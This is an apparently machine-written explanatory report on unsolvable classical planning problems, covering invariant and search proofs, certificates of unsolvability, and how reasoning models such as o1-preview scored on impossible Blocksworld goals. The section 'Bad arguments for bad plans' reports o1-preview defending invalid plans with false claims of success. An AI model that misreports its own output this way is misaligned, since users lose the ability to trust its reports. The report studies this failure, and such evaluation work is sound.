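# Recognizing Unsolvable Planning Problems: A Test for Reasoning Models

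## What does it mean for a planning problem to have no solution, and how can that be shown?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions, called a plan, that achieves a goal. Programs called planners take a description of the starting situation, the available actions and the goal, and return a plan. Most research assumes that a plan exists and looks for it, as Pozanco, Totis and colleagues observe in *Planning Task Shielding* (2026). But some problems have no plan, and the correct answer is then that none exists. For example, a delivery company may have no truck in the city where the parcel must go, or a puzzle may start from a position that no series of moves can turn into the target.

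Sometimes people hope that a planning problem has no solution. An analyst can describe a computer network as a planning problem whose goal is a successful break-in, and a proof that no plan exists then shows that the network, as described, is safe. Pozanco and colleagues give the example of an office approval workflow in which no application should ever be both approved and escalated. A planner finds a three-step plan that reaches that state, so the workflow has a flaw. If no plan existed, the workflow would be sound on this point.

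An ordinary language model produces its answer one piece of text after another. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first to draw wide attention from planning researchers. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) treated it as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model". Because OpenAI had published few details, they guessed that it combined extra training that favours useful reasoning steps with a procedure that spends more computation on some questions than on others. A classical planner records the situations it has examined and can tell when none remain, but nothing guarantees that a reasoning model's text covers every situation.

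### States, actions and plans

The standard formalism for simple planning problems is STRIPS, which dates from 1971. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) defines a problem as a tuple ⟨V, A, I, G⟩. V is a finite set of atoms, which are basic facts that can be true or false, such as "block a is on the table". A state is the set of atoms true at one moment. A is a finite set of actions, and I is the initial state. G is the set of atoms that must be true at the end, and any state that contains all of them is a goal state.

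A is the set of actions. Each action o has preconditions pre(o), facts it adds, add(o), and facts it deletes, del(o). The action is applicable in a state s if s contains all its preconditions, and applying it produces the state

s[o] = (s \ del(o)) ∪ add(o).

A valid plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that ends in a goal state. A problem is unsolvable if no valid plan of any length exists. If a search finds no plan of fifty steps or fewer, a longer one may still exist. However, a solvable problem with n atoms always has a plan of fewer than 2ⁿ steps, because there are at most 2ⁿ states and any plan that visits a state twice can be shortened by removing the actions between the visits. An exhaustive search can therefore decide, in principle, whether a problem is unsolvable.

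Researchers usually write these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Whether a problem is solvable depends only on these files. A person without a key might break the door, but a plan can do that only if the domain file includes an action for breaking doors. An unsolvable problem stays unsolvable when its names are changed, because to a classical planner it is still the same problem. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a widely used set of planning tests for language models, includes obfuscated domains, in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of objects, facts and actions.

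### Four blocks and an impossible goal

PlanBench draws many of its tests from Blocksworld, a domain in which one hand moves blocks about on a table. It has four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | the hand holds x | all three preconditions |
| put-down x | the hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
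| stack x y | the hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x, y is clear |
| unstack x y | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x, y is clear | all three preconditions |

Valmeekam and colleagues turned solvable Blocksworld problems into unsolvable ones by adding a single "x is on y" condition to the goal. In one of their published examples, four blocks start in a tower, with a on b, b on c, c on d, and d on the table. The goal is for c to be on d and d to be on c.

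This is clearly impossible with real blocks, but the formal problem contains no gravity or geometry, so a proof has to come from the table of actions. One way is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that no action can destroy. Here the invariant is that no block ever rests on itself, directly or through other blocks, so the blocks never form a cycle. The starting tower has no cycle. Picking up, putting down and unstacking add no "on" fact, so they cannot create one. Stacking x on y creates a cycle only if y is x or already rests on x, directly or through other blocks. The hand can lift only a clear block, so nothing was on x when it was picked up. A held block is not clear, and blocks can be stacked only on clear blocks, so nothing has been placed on x since, and x cannot be stacked on itself. Stacking therefore cannot create a cycle either. The goal is a cycle of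 two blocks, so no sequence of actions reaches it.

The other proof uses no insight at all. List every state that the actions can reach from the start and check that none is a goal state. When the hand is empty, the four blocks stand in one or more towers:

- one tower: 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders;
- two towers: 24 ways to split them three and one, and 12 ways to split them two and two, so 36;
- three towers: 12 ways to choose which block sits on which other;
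- four towers: 1 way, all blocks on the table.

That makes 73 states with the hand empty. When the hand holds a block, there are four choices for that block, and the other three can be arranged in 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 ways, which makes 52 more states. All 125 states are reachable, since the hand can take any tower apart and build any other. Block c is on d in 19 of them, and d is on c in another 19. No state is in both groups, which completes the proof.

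With ten blocks, the same count gives 104,906,621 states, so the proof by search requires a computer and some time. The proof by invariant still takes only a paragraph, because the argument about cycles is the same for any number of blocks.

### Why "no plan" is harder to check than a plan

A plan validator such as VAL checks a plan by running it from the initial state. It checks each action's preconditions, updates the state, and tests whether the goal holds at the end, so an eight-step plan takes eight steps to check. Running a plan cannot establish that no plan exists, because that claim is about every reachable state. A convincing argument must show that none of these states satisfies the goal, either by checking each one or by finding a property they all share that rules the goal out. A failed plan is poor evidence that a problem is unsolvable, because solvable problems also have many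 action sequences that fail.

Complexity theory limits how short such arguments can be. Bylander (1994) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes, and a complete problem is as hard as any in the class. A procedure that decides whether a plan exists also decides whether none does, so recognizing unsolvability has the same complexity. If every unsolvable problem had a proof of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, then NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short checkable proofs, would equal PSPACE, which few complexity theorists believe. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) state in *Formally Verified Certification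 of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that, unless NP equals PSPACE, proofs of unsolvability can be exponentially long in the worst case.

Plans, like proofs of unsolvability, can be exponentially long in the worst case. The shortest solution to the Towers of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so even a solvable problem may have no short plan to demonstrate that it is solvable. In the problems people usually pose, however, plans run to tens of steps and reachable states to millions or more, so checking a plan is much easier than searching every state. PSPACE-completeness also describes planning problems in general, and a particular problem may be much easier. Bylander identified restricted classes in which planning is tractable, and Wang and Abdulaziz note that carefully designed proofs of unsolvability stay short for large classes of problems. The four-block problem has a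 proof of a few lines, so PSPACE-completeness does not excuse getting it wrong.

### Where unsolvability comes from

Some unsolvable problems take much more work to recognize than others. Most of the examples below come from *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026), which created ten unsolvable tasks by making small changes to solvable ones.

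Contradictory goals are the easiest to see, at least for a reader who knows the domain. The goal "c on d and d on c" looks wrong before any planning starts, largely because of the word "on". If a random string replaces that word, the reader has to work out from the preconditions and effects that the relation can never form a cycle. This is the same invariant proof as above, but without a mental picture to help.

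A missing resource is a little harder to spot. In a logistics task, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues removed the only truck in the destination city. The goal and every action still make sense, so a solver finds the gap only by working back from the last leg of the delivery and asking what could carry it out. In another task, a robot begins with neither gripper free and neither holding a ball, so it can never pick one up. This problem arises at the first useful step, which seems to make it easier to recognize. Of the 22 correct "unsolvable" answers that the four models in the study gave when writing complete plans, 13 were on that single task. The numbers are small, and the models, which included GPT-4o, had no reasoning training.

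Proving that a problem is unsolvable because of a capacity limit requires counting. The same study lowered a server's capacity below the traffic it had to absorb. Each assignment of traffic looks fine until the server is full, so the proof requires adding up the demand and comparing it with the capacity. A much-disputed river-crossing test includes a similar case, in which the boat is too small for its passengers. Simple addition can't settle that case because there are also rules about who may be left together.

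Unsolvability that comes from irreversible dead ends is even harder to show. A dead end is a state from which no goal state is reachable, and solvable problems can have them too. Suppose a van has five units of fuel and cannot refuel, and each of two deliveries uses three. The van can make either delivery but not both. To prove the problem unsolvable, one has to show that every first move leads to a dead end, or that the deliveries together need more fuel than the van has. This is quick with two deliveries, but it can take a great deal of search with twelve deliveries, shared roads and several vans.

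Parity is the least visible cause of unsolvability, because nothing looks wrong locally. In the 15-puzzle, numbered tiles slide about a four-by-four frame with one empty square. Suppose the puzzle starts as the finished picture with two tiles exchanged. A player can get most of the tiles into place and seem nearly done, but the puzzle can't be solved. Every move swaps the empty square with a neighbouring tile, which switches the arrangement between an even and an odd permutation. If the frame is coloured like a chessboard, every move also shifts the empty square to the opposite colour. The permutation's parity and the empty square's colour therefore always change together. Exchanging two tiles while leaving the empty square in place would change only the parity, so no series of moves can do it. Exhaustive search would have to go through more than ten trillion positions to reach the same conclusion.

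General-purpose planners have had trouble with this argument. In *Detecting Unsolvability Based on Separating Functions*, Christen, Eriksson and colleagues (2022) cited the sliding-tile puzzle as a case where a short proof is known but no existing planner could capture it without prohibitive effort. They proposed using a separating function, which assigns values to states so that the values alone prove one state unreachable from another. Parity is such a function. Their algorithm constructs these functions automatically from the PDDL files, and it succeeded on sliding tiles, Lights Out and Peg Solitaire.

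### How classical planners prove that no plan exists

The most direct method, used above for the 125 states, is to explore forward from the initial state until no new states turn up. The planner reports failure if none of the states found is a goal state. It can also work backward, collecting every state from which the goal is reachable. If the complete collection doesn't include the initial state, the problem has no solution. Symbolic search handles large numbers of states at once by storing them as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that represents a logical formula. Eriksson and colleagues count symbolic search among the strongest current approaches.

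A heuristic, which is a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, can shorten the search. Some heuristics return infinity when the calculation shows that the goal cannot be reached from a state. The planner can then discard that state without exploring the states that follow from it. If the estimate for the initial state is infinite, the problem has no solution and no search is needed.

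How well this works depends on what the heuristic ignores. A common heuristic ignores all delete effects, so a fact stays true once it becomes true. If the goal is unreachable even in this easier version of the problem, it is unreachable in the real one. On the four blocks, this test fails to detect that the problem is unsolvable. Block c starts on d, and without delete effects that fact stays true even after c is moved. Unstacking a, b and c in turn clears d, and the hand can then pick up d and stack it on c, which makes both halves of the goal true.

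A stronger family, written hᵐ, checks which combinations of up to m facts could ever be true together. Setting m = 2 is enough to show that the four-block problem is unsolvable. For c to land on d while d is on c, the hand would have to be holding c with d on top of it, and that pair of facts can never arise. If the goal is instead a on b, b on c and c on a, pairs are not enough, since any two of these facts describe an ordinary tower of three, and finding the contradiction takes m = 3. Larger values of m find more contradictions but require more computation.

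Abstraction can also show that a problem is unsolvable. Merge-and-shrink heuristics and pattern databases group states together to form a smaller problem in which everything possible in the original remains possible. If the smaller problem has no solution, the original has none either.

For a long time planners did all this mainly as a by-product of looking for plans. In 2016 the field held a competition, the Unsolvability IPC, for recognizing problems that have no plan. The rules, on its page *Unsolvability International Planning Competition*, gave each planner 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem and let it answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown". The organizers wanted a mix of solvable and unsolvable problems with no superficial difference between them, and they wanted some of the solvable ones to be hard. Only correct "unsolvable" answers earned points. A planner that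 called a solvable problem unsolvable was disqualified from that domain, so that nobody could gain by giving up on hard problems and calling them unsolvable.

The strongest entries combined many methods. Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Downward Aidos*, described three portfolios that mixed existing techniques from the planner Fast Downward with three new ones. All three variants proved more tasks unsolvable than any other competitor, according to the later code release, *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020). Other work tries to learn how to recognize dead ends. *Learning Generalized Unsolvability Heuristics for Classical Planning* describes how a program can exhaustively explore small problems from a domain, label every state, and learn from these labels a formula meant to characterize the dead ends of the entire domain. The formula may be wrong for larger problems.

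### Certificates of unsolvability

Disqualification only works if the organizers already know which problems are solvable, which an ordinary user does not. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert wrote in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* (2018) that a user told that a task is unsolvable had "no choice but to trust the planner blindly". Planners have bugs, and Eriksson and colleagues point out that researchers had published several flawed versions of one popular search-reduction technique.

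Their solution in 2017 was to have the planner hand over a certificate, a proof that an independent program can check. The certificate is a set S of states that meets three conditions:

1. S contains the initial state.
2. S contains no goal state.
3. S is inductive, meaning that every action applicable in a state of S leads to another state of S.

A plan that starts in such a set can never leave it, and the goal is outside, so a problem with a valid certificate is unsolvable. Conversely, every unsolvable problem has a valid certificate, because the set of all reachable states meets the three conditions.

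For the four blocks, the 125 reachable states form a certificate, but the set of all states without a cycle does not. A state can be any combination of atoms, even a physically impossible one. In one such state, the hand holds c while d, which is clear, sits on c. This state has no cycle, but stacking c on d is applicable and creates one, so the set is not inductive. Repairing it requires adding the facts that the proof above used in passing. The hand holds at most one block, and none when it is empty. No block has more than one other directly on it, nothing sits on a block that is clear or held, and a held block is not clear. People tend to leave such facts out of an argument, but a certificate checker requires them.

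Eriksson and colleagues describe the set S by a logical formula, because listing its states one by one would make most certificates too large to use. For each action, the checker combines this formula with one describing what the action does, and checks that the result implies the formula for S again in the state afterwards. For suitable kinds of formula, such as binary decision diagrams, this takes time polynomial in the size of the certificate and the problem. Each pair found by h², such as "never both c on d and d on c", becomes one short clause, and the list of all such clauses is a certificate. A planner that searches with heuristics can build its certificate from the states it expanded and a smaller certificate for each state it discarded.

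Certifying unsolvability required a tolerable amount of extra computation. Eriksson and colleagues added certificates to Fast Downward and ran it on 702 unsolvable tasks with the competition's 30-minute limit. Using a heuristic that ignores delete effects, the ordinary planner proved 212 tasks unsolvable. The certifying version proved 136, and the checker, given four hours per task, confirmed 123 of these. With merge-and-shrink, the numbers were 223, 191 and 155. The checker ran out of time or memory on every certificate it did not confirm. With either heuristic, only 10 of the 20 sliding-tile tasks were proved unsolvable, which is consistent with what Christen and colleagues later wrote about parity.

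Later work extends the idea beyond this basic setting. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning (2025)* uses an invariant over states and the cost spent so far to certify that no plan exists below a given cost. Wang and Abdulaziz deal with actions that take time and overlap. To make the checking itself trustworthy, they prove their translation correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for formal mathematical proof, and use a certificate checker that had already been formally proved correct.

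### How a model can respond, and how to score it

A reasoning model that receives the four-block problem supplies no certificate unless somebody asks for one, and usually not then. It returns text. For the experiments in this report, four kinds of response matter:

- An explicit statement that no plan exists. This is the only correct answer. It is the one o1-preview gave to this particular problem, though not to most problems of its kind.
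- An empty answer, such as a blank or a bare marker for an empty plan. Valmeekam and colleagues counted these as wrong, since an empty plan is correct only when the goal already holds.
- An invalid plan. It may contain an action whose preconditions do not hold, or it may run without a hitch and miss the goal. Taking the tower apart and stacking d on c is of the second sort: every action is applicable, and at the end c is on the table.
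- A false claim of success, in which the model adds an argument that its invalid plan works. In one case Valmeekam and colleagues describe, o1-preview argued that a goal condition should count because it had been true at some point along the way. On the four blocks this would mean that c was on d at the start and d is on c now, so both conditions are met.

Models often give an invalid plan together with a false claim that it works, and many studies do not separate the two. Readers may be less likely to check a plan that comes with an argument for its success than one presented alone. Some models also reply that they could not find a plan. This is a form of abstention, like the competition's "unknown", and leaves open whether a plan exists.

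The wording of the question affects these counts. Valmeekam and colleagues told the model to provide only a plan, so o1-preview had to depart from the instructions to answer correctly, and a low score may partly reflect obedience to them. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues offered an explicit "unsolvable" option.

Two rates summarize the results in the rest of this report. The detection rate is the share of unsolvable problems that a model explicitly calls unsolvable. The false impossibility rate is the share of solvable problems that it calls unsolvable. The names for these rates vary in the literature. Valmeekam and colleagues write "true negatives" and "false negatives", while Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues write "detection" and "false abstention". In the 2016 competition, a wrong answer of "unsolvable" counted as a false positive, which Valmeekam and colleagues would call a false negative.

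Either rate is easy to perfect on its own. A program that always outputs "no plan exists" has a detection rate of 100%, and one that never does has a false impossibility rate of zero. Language models before o1 behaved roughly like the second program, since Valmeekam and colleagues report that both rates were generally 0% for them. A program that outputs "no plan exists" at random 30% of the time scores 30% on both. A detection rate is therefore informative only to the extent that it exceeds the false impossibility rate on comparable problems. The problems need to be comparable because a model can score well by reacting to length if the unsolvable ones are short and the solvable ones are long.

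Even the two rates together do not tell a user how far to believe a particular "no plan exists". That also depends on how common unsolvable problems are. Let d be the detection rate, f the false impossibility rate and u the share of problems that are unsolvable. The share of "impossible" answers that are correct is

d·u / (d·u + f·(1 − u)).

Suppose a model calls 80% of unsolvable problems impossible (d = 80%) and wrongly says the same of 5% of solvable ones (f = 5%). If half the problems are unsolvable, 94% of its "impossible" answers are right. If one in ten is unsolvable, 64% are right, and if one in a hundred is, about 14% are.

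## Do reasoning models recognize unsolvable Blocksworld problems?

According to Valmeekam and colleagues, OpenAI claimed when it launched o1-preview in September 2024 that o1 could now accurately identify problems that have no solution. They cite a social media post by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, which they list as "o1 gets it right almost always". They tested the claim within about a week of the release. Their experiment is small, and newer models have long since overtaken o1-preview, but it is still the main evidence on how a reasoning model handles unsolvable problems written in PDDL.

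### One hundred impossible goals

Valmeekam and colleagues started with PlanBench's standard set of 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 steps. They had been testing new models on this set since 2022, and no ordinary language model had come close to solving all of it. The best, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, found valid plans for 62.6% of the problems. OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, o1-mini, solved 56.6%, while o1-preview solved 587 problems, or 97.8%.

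The researchers made the unsolvable set from 100 of these problems by adding one impossible "on" condition to each goal. Every unsolvable problem therefore has a solvable counterpart with the same blocks in the same starting position. Because o1-preview solved nearly all problems of this size, size alone can't explain any failures on the altered ones. The researchers also ran the test in an obfuscated domain, where the names of actions and facts were random strings of sixteen characters.

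| o1-preview's answers | Blocksworld | Obfuscated Blocksworld (random strings) |
|---|---|---|
| **100 unsolvable problems** | | |
| States that no plan exists | 27% | 16% |
| Empty answer | 19% | 5% |
| Full, invalid plan | 54% | 79% |
| **600 solvable problems** | | |
| Valid plan | 97.8% | 37.3% |
| Wrongly states that no plan exists | 0% | 11.5% |

With ordinary names, o1-preview gave a complete plan for more than half of the unsolvable problems. Its empty answers were just a dot or a marker such as "[empty plan]", with no explanation. Counting all of them as correct would still leave the detection rate far below "almost always", at 46% with ordinary names and 21% with random strings.

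Still, o1-preview's 27% was an improvement on the 0% of earlier models. A sample of 100 leaves a wide margin of error, roughly 19% to 36%, but even the low end is well above zero. The model also called none of the 600 solvable problems impossible, so whenever it called an ordinary Blocksworld problem impossible in this test, it was right.

On the obfuscated problems, o1-preview correctly identified 16% of the unsolvable ones, but it also called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible (69 of 600). With samples of this size, a gap of 4.5 percentage points could easily be chance (a standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.2), so there is no good evidence that o1-preview could tell unsolvable problems from solvable ones without the familiar names. It found valid plans for only 37.3% of the solvable obfuscated problems, and some of its "no plan" answers may just have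 been failures on hard problems. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the false claims of impossibility as a downside of the new ability.

### How hard were these problems?

In Blocksworld one can say exactly which goals are impossible. Suppose that the goal consists only of "on" conditions, as it does in the published examples. It is then reachable if it passes three checks, and unreachable if it fails any of them:

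- no block is directly on two others;
- no block has two others directly on it;
- no chain of blocks closes into a cycle.

A goal that fails any of the three checks contradicts an invariant of the domain. If it passes all three, it describes an ordinary set of towers, which the hand can always build by putting every block on the table and stacking from the bottom up. All 100 problems must therefore fail at least one check, and a solver can find the failure by reading the goal, without searching or looking at the starting position.

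Valmeekam and colleagues print two of the problems in full. One is the four-block problem discussed earlier, whose goal is a cycle. The other comes from the obfuscated set. In ordinary names, its goal is to have a on d and b on both a and d, which would require b to be in two places at once. The version that o1-preview received replaces "on" with b6e9q4r60gagvdcn.

Showing that this is impossible takes a few steps. Only one action creates the relation, and it requires a fact about b that, in ordinary names, means the hand is holding b. The hand can get hold of b only by picking it up from the table or by lifting it off another block, which deletes the relation between the two blocks. So b is always in exactly one place, and the goal is unreachable. o1-preview answered both printed problems correctly.

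A computer can also determine whether any of the 100 problems is solvable by brute force, because five blocks have only 866 reachable states, counted the same way as the 125 for four blocks. Fast Downward, the classical planner the researchers used for comparison, solved all 600 solvable problems in about a quarter of a second each.

Because these contradictions are easy to detect, missing most of them is much more informative than a high score would be. Blocksworld has no dead ends, since the hand can undo any move, and no fuel or capacity to run out of, so only the goal itself can make a problem unsolvable. A model could learn the three checks, score 100%, and still be unable to tell that a van lacks the fuel for its deliveries or that a sliding-tile puzzle has the wrong parity. For the same reason, o1-preview's 27% can't serve as an estimate of its detection rate on those other kinds of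 problem.

### Bad arguments for bad plans

o1-preview sometimes defended its wrong answers. Valmeekam and colleagues describe two cases, without saying how common they were. One is the argument already mentioned, that a goal condition counts if it held at an earlier moment. In the other, the goal included a on c, and the model's plan ended with a on b and b on c. It explained in a brief parenthesis that a was somewhere above c, and that this should count as being on top of it.

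Both arguments replace the problem with an easier one. If each condition only had to hold at some point, nearly all of the 100 problems would become solvable, because the hand could achieve the conditions one after another. Reading "on" as "above" would make fewer of them solvable. It works when one condition skips a level of a tower, as in the obfuscated example, where a tower with b on a and a on d would satisfy all three conditions. It doesn't work for a cycle, because no block can be above itself.

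The second argument has some basis in everyday English, since people say that a book is on the table when it lies on another book that is on the table. To rule out such quibbles, Valmeekam and colleagues rewrote the prompts for the unsolvable problems in PDDL instead of natural language. In PDDL, "on a c" is a separate fact, and the only action that makes it true is stacking a directly on c. A plan validator would reject both of o1-preview's plans.

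The paper does not make clear whether the two cases came from the earlier wording or the later one. If the "above" argument answered a plain-English question, it was partly a dispute about what a word means. The argument about earlier moments is harder to excuse in either language, because a request to bring something about normally means that it should be true at the end. The researchers evidently tried both wordings but give no results for the earlier one, and a comparison would have been useful.

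Valmeekam and colleagues joke that o1 seems to have gone from "hallucinating" to "gaslighting". Gaslighting is deliberate, however, and nothing in the two cases suggests an intention to deceive. Because OpenAI kept o1's chain of reasoning hidden, outside researchers could not see whether it contained the contradiction before the plan appeared, or whether o1 produced the argument only after writing the plan.

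### An instruction to give only a plan

The prompt did not tell o1-preview that a problem might have no solution. Valmeekam and colleagues gave it the domain and problem files, described this information as correct, and told it to find a plan that satisfies the goal. They specified a format for the actions and ended with "Do not provide anything else in your answer." The correct answer, that no plan exists, breaks these instructions, so o1-preview may have returned a list of actions even where its hidden reasoning had found the contradiction.

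This makes the empty answers look better, because an empty list of actions is perhaps the closest thing to "none" that the format allows. It is still formally a wrong answer, but a single dot could mean either that no actions are needed or that no plan exists.

Some details in the paper suggest that the instruction did not cause most of the failures. Valmeekam and colleagues report that o1-preview did not always follow explicit formatting rules, and they had to use another model, GPT-4o-mini, to convert its plans into PDDL. In one printed example, they asked for just the actions, in plain English, but o1-preview explained every step. In a printed PDDL example with six blocks, however, it returned only actions, so the PDDL wording may have had more effect.

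Strict obedience to the prompt also does not easily explain o1-preview's 69 false claims that solvable obfuscated problems had no plan, since the printed prompts for those problems ask only for the actions in the plan. And if o1-preview had recognized every contradiction and left it unreported only because of the instruction, changing the names in the problem should have made no difference. But the share of full, invalid plans rose from 54% with ordinary names to 79% with random strings, too large a change to be chance.

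This last comparison is flawed, however, because it is unclear whether the obfuscated prompt included a worked example. Valmeekam and colleagues label the run "1-shot" in their results, meaning that the prompt had one example, but the prompt they print has none. If it did include an example of a solvable problem with its plan, that could have made the model more likely to write a plan.

The contrast between 97.8% and 27% is similarly hard to interpret. The researchers print a natural-language prompt for the 600 solvable problems and a PDDL prompt for the unsolvable ones. They had found in earlier work that ordinary language models do better with natural language, so the change of format may account for part of the drop. They do not report how o1-preview did on the 600 solvable problems in PDDL, and it is unclear which format they used for the two false impossibility rates.

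A direct test would run the same unsolvable problems twice, once with the original prompt and once with an added sentence such as "if no plan exists, say so". It would also run the solvable twins with both prompts, because the added sentence might lead the model to call solvable problems impossible. No such comparison appears to have been published for any reasoning model. The October 2026 test by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did offer an "unsolvable" answer, but models without reasoning training still recognized unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of runs.

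The 27% is therefore a poor measure of how many contradictions o1-preview could notice. It also comes from one early version of one model, run at a temperature of 1.0, which made each answer partly a matter of chance. The result about behaviour is more solid. Given a formal problem and a plain request for a plan, o1-preview usually returned a plan that could not work, so the launch claim was wrong under these conditions. The conditions are realistic because a program that passes a model's plan to a robot or a scheduling system needs the answer in a fixed format, and a developer who assumes that every problem has a solution may not include a way for the model to report that there is none.

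### Follow-ups to the 2024 test

The same research group published two follow-up papers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, October 2024) reports the same results on unsolvable problems and adds no models to that part of the test. The journal version, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities of the Reasoning Model O1* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), mentions "similar evaluations" of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025. Its abstract does not state whether these evaluations included unsolvable problems and gives no detection rate for R1.

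Other researchers mostly studied whether models could find plans or answer simpler questions about actions. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) broke planning into small questions and had models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Most models scored below 65%, and reasoning models struggled as well. The original ACPBench included questions about reachability, which is whether a given fact can ever become true. Proving that a problem is unsolvable depends on such judgements, so weakness on the small questions suggests that models may also struggle to recognize unsolvable problems.

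In July 2025, language models still often produced faulty plans. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared them with Fast Downward by the share of planned actions that could be carried out. Fast Downward scored 100%. The full version of o1 did best among the language models, at 73.4%. DeepSeek R1 reached 55.9%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning mode on reached 51.1%, less than the 67.9% of the older Claude Sonnet 3.5.

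### Planning has improved enormously

Results changed with the next generation of models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which was first published in November 2025 and has since been revised to include newer models. The problems covered eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, ranging from Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban to running an elevator and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and the researchers checked every plan with VAL. For comparison, they ran three classical planners, including Scorpion Maidu, which had won the competition's track for finding any valid plan. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem.

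| System | All domains (360 problems) | All domains, obfuscated | Blocksworld (45 problems) | Blocksworld, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

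Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best classical planner. These problems have up to 477 blocks, while PlanBench's have at most five. o1-preview had solved only 23.6% of 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks. Some of the newer models' valid plans have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 steps in the elevator domain.

Random names reduce performance much less than they used to. DeepSeek R1 solved about 41% fewer problems with random names than with ordinary ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved less than 6% fewer. Corrêa and colleagues examined Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, which Google lets users see, and found that the model often identified the domain from its structure alone. It did so consistently for Blocksworld and three other domains, and never for the remaining four. Recognizing the domain cannot fully explain Gemini's small drop, though, because in those four domains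 it solved only seven fewer problems than with ordinary names.

The study by Corrêa and colleagues does not measure whether models recognize unsolvable problems, and it does not mention any among its 360 problems. Like Valmeekam and colleagues, they told the models to provide only the plan, and they counted only valid plans. A model that reported finding no plan would therefore have scored the same as one that gave an invalid plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the problems with ordinary names, but the study does not divide these failures into invalid plans, empty answers and claims that no plan exists, so the model's false impossibility rate is also unknown. Corrêa and colleagues intend to publish their logs once a journal accepts the paper. Anyone could then count the false claims of impossibility on problems that another system had solved.

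### Would a better planner notice an impossible goal?

There is some reason to think they do. Gemini's reasoning often followed the simple method of putting every block on the table and then building the towers from scratch. This requires working out the order of blocks in each tower, starting from the bottom. If the goal is impossible, this soon fails, because a cycle has no bottom block and a block that belongs in two places turns up twice. A model that works systematically through hundreds of blocks should run into such a contradiction in a problem with only five. And if it can recognize Blocksworld when the problem is obfuscated with random strings, it can still apply what it knows about real blocks.

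But o1-preview could also solve almost every five-block problem, and it still wrote full plans for most of the impossible ones. High scores on solvable problems evidently do not guarantee that a model will detect unsolvable ones. A model can reach a contradiction and continue by dropping one of the conditions or reinterpreting it, as o1-preview did with "on". Tests that contain only solvable problems may even favour this, because on those problems an apparent contradiction is always the solver's own mistake.

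Finding very short plans is also a different skill from recognizing that no plan exists. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 often finds Blocksworld plans that are as short as possible or nearly so. If the shortest plan for a problem has twelve steps, the problem can't be solved in eleven. But a model can find the twelve-step plan by building the towers efficiently, without establishing that a shorter one is impossible.

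*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested a language model on solvable Blocksworld problems while gradually replacing the names of the facts. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% when every name was new. The additional failures were malformed or inapplicable actions. The model never refused to produce a plan, so it never wrongly gave up on a solvable problem, but it also gave no sign that it was having difficulty.

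The experiment could not measure detection, because Debnath and colleagues had left out every problem for which a limited search found no plan.

Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably do much better than o1-preview on the original 100 problems, especially if the prompt allowed "no plan exists" as an answer. This is only a guess, because no published result has turned up for GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or any later reasoning model on unsolvable PDDL problems. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues reviewed earlier work in October 2026, the figure they cited for a reasoning model was still o1-preview's 27%. Cost is hardly the obstacle, since Valmeekam and colleagues estimated that running 100 problems through o1-preview cost about $42.

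## What happened when reasoning models were given impossible river-crossing puzzles?

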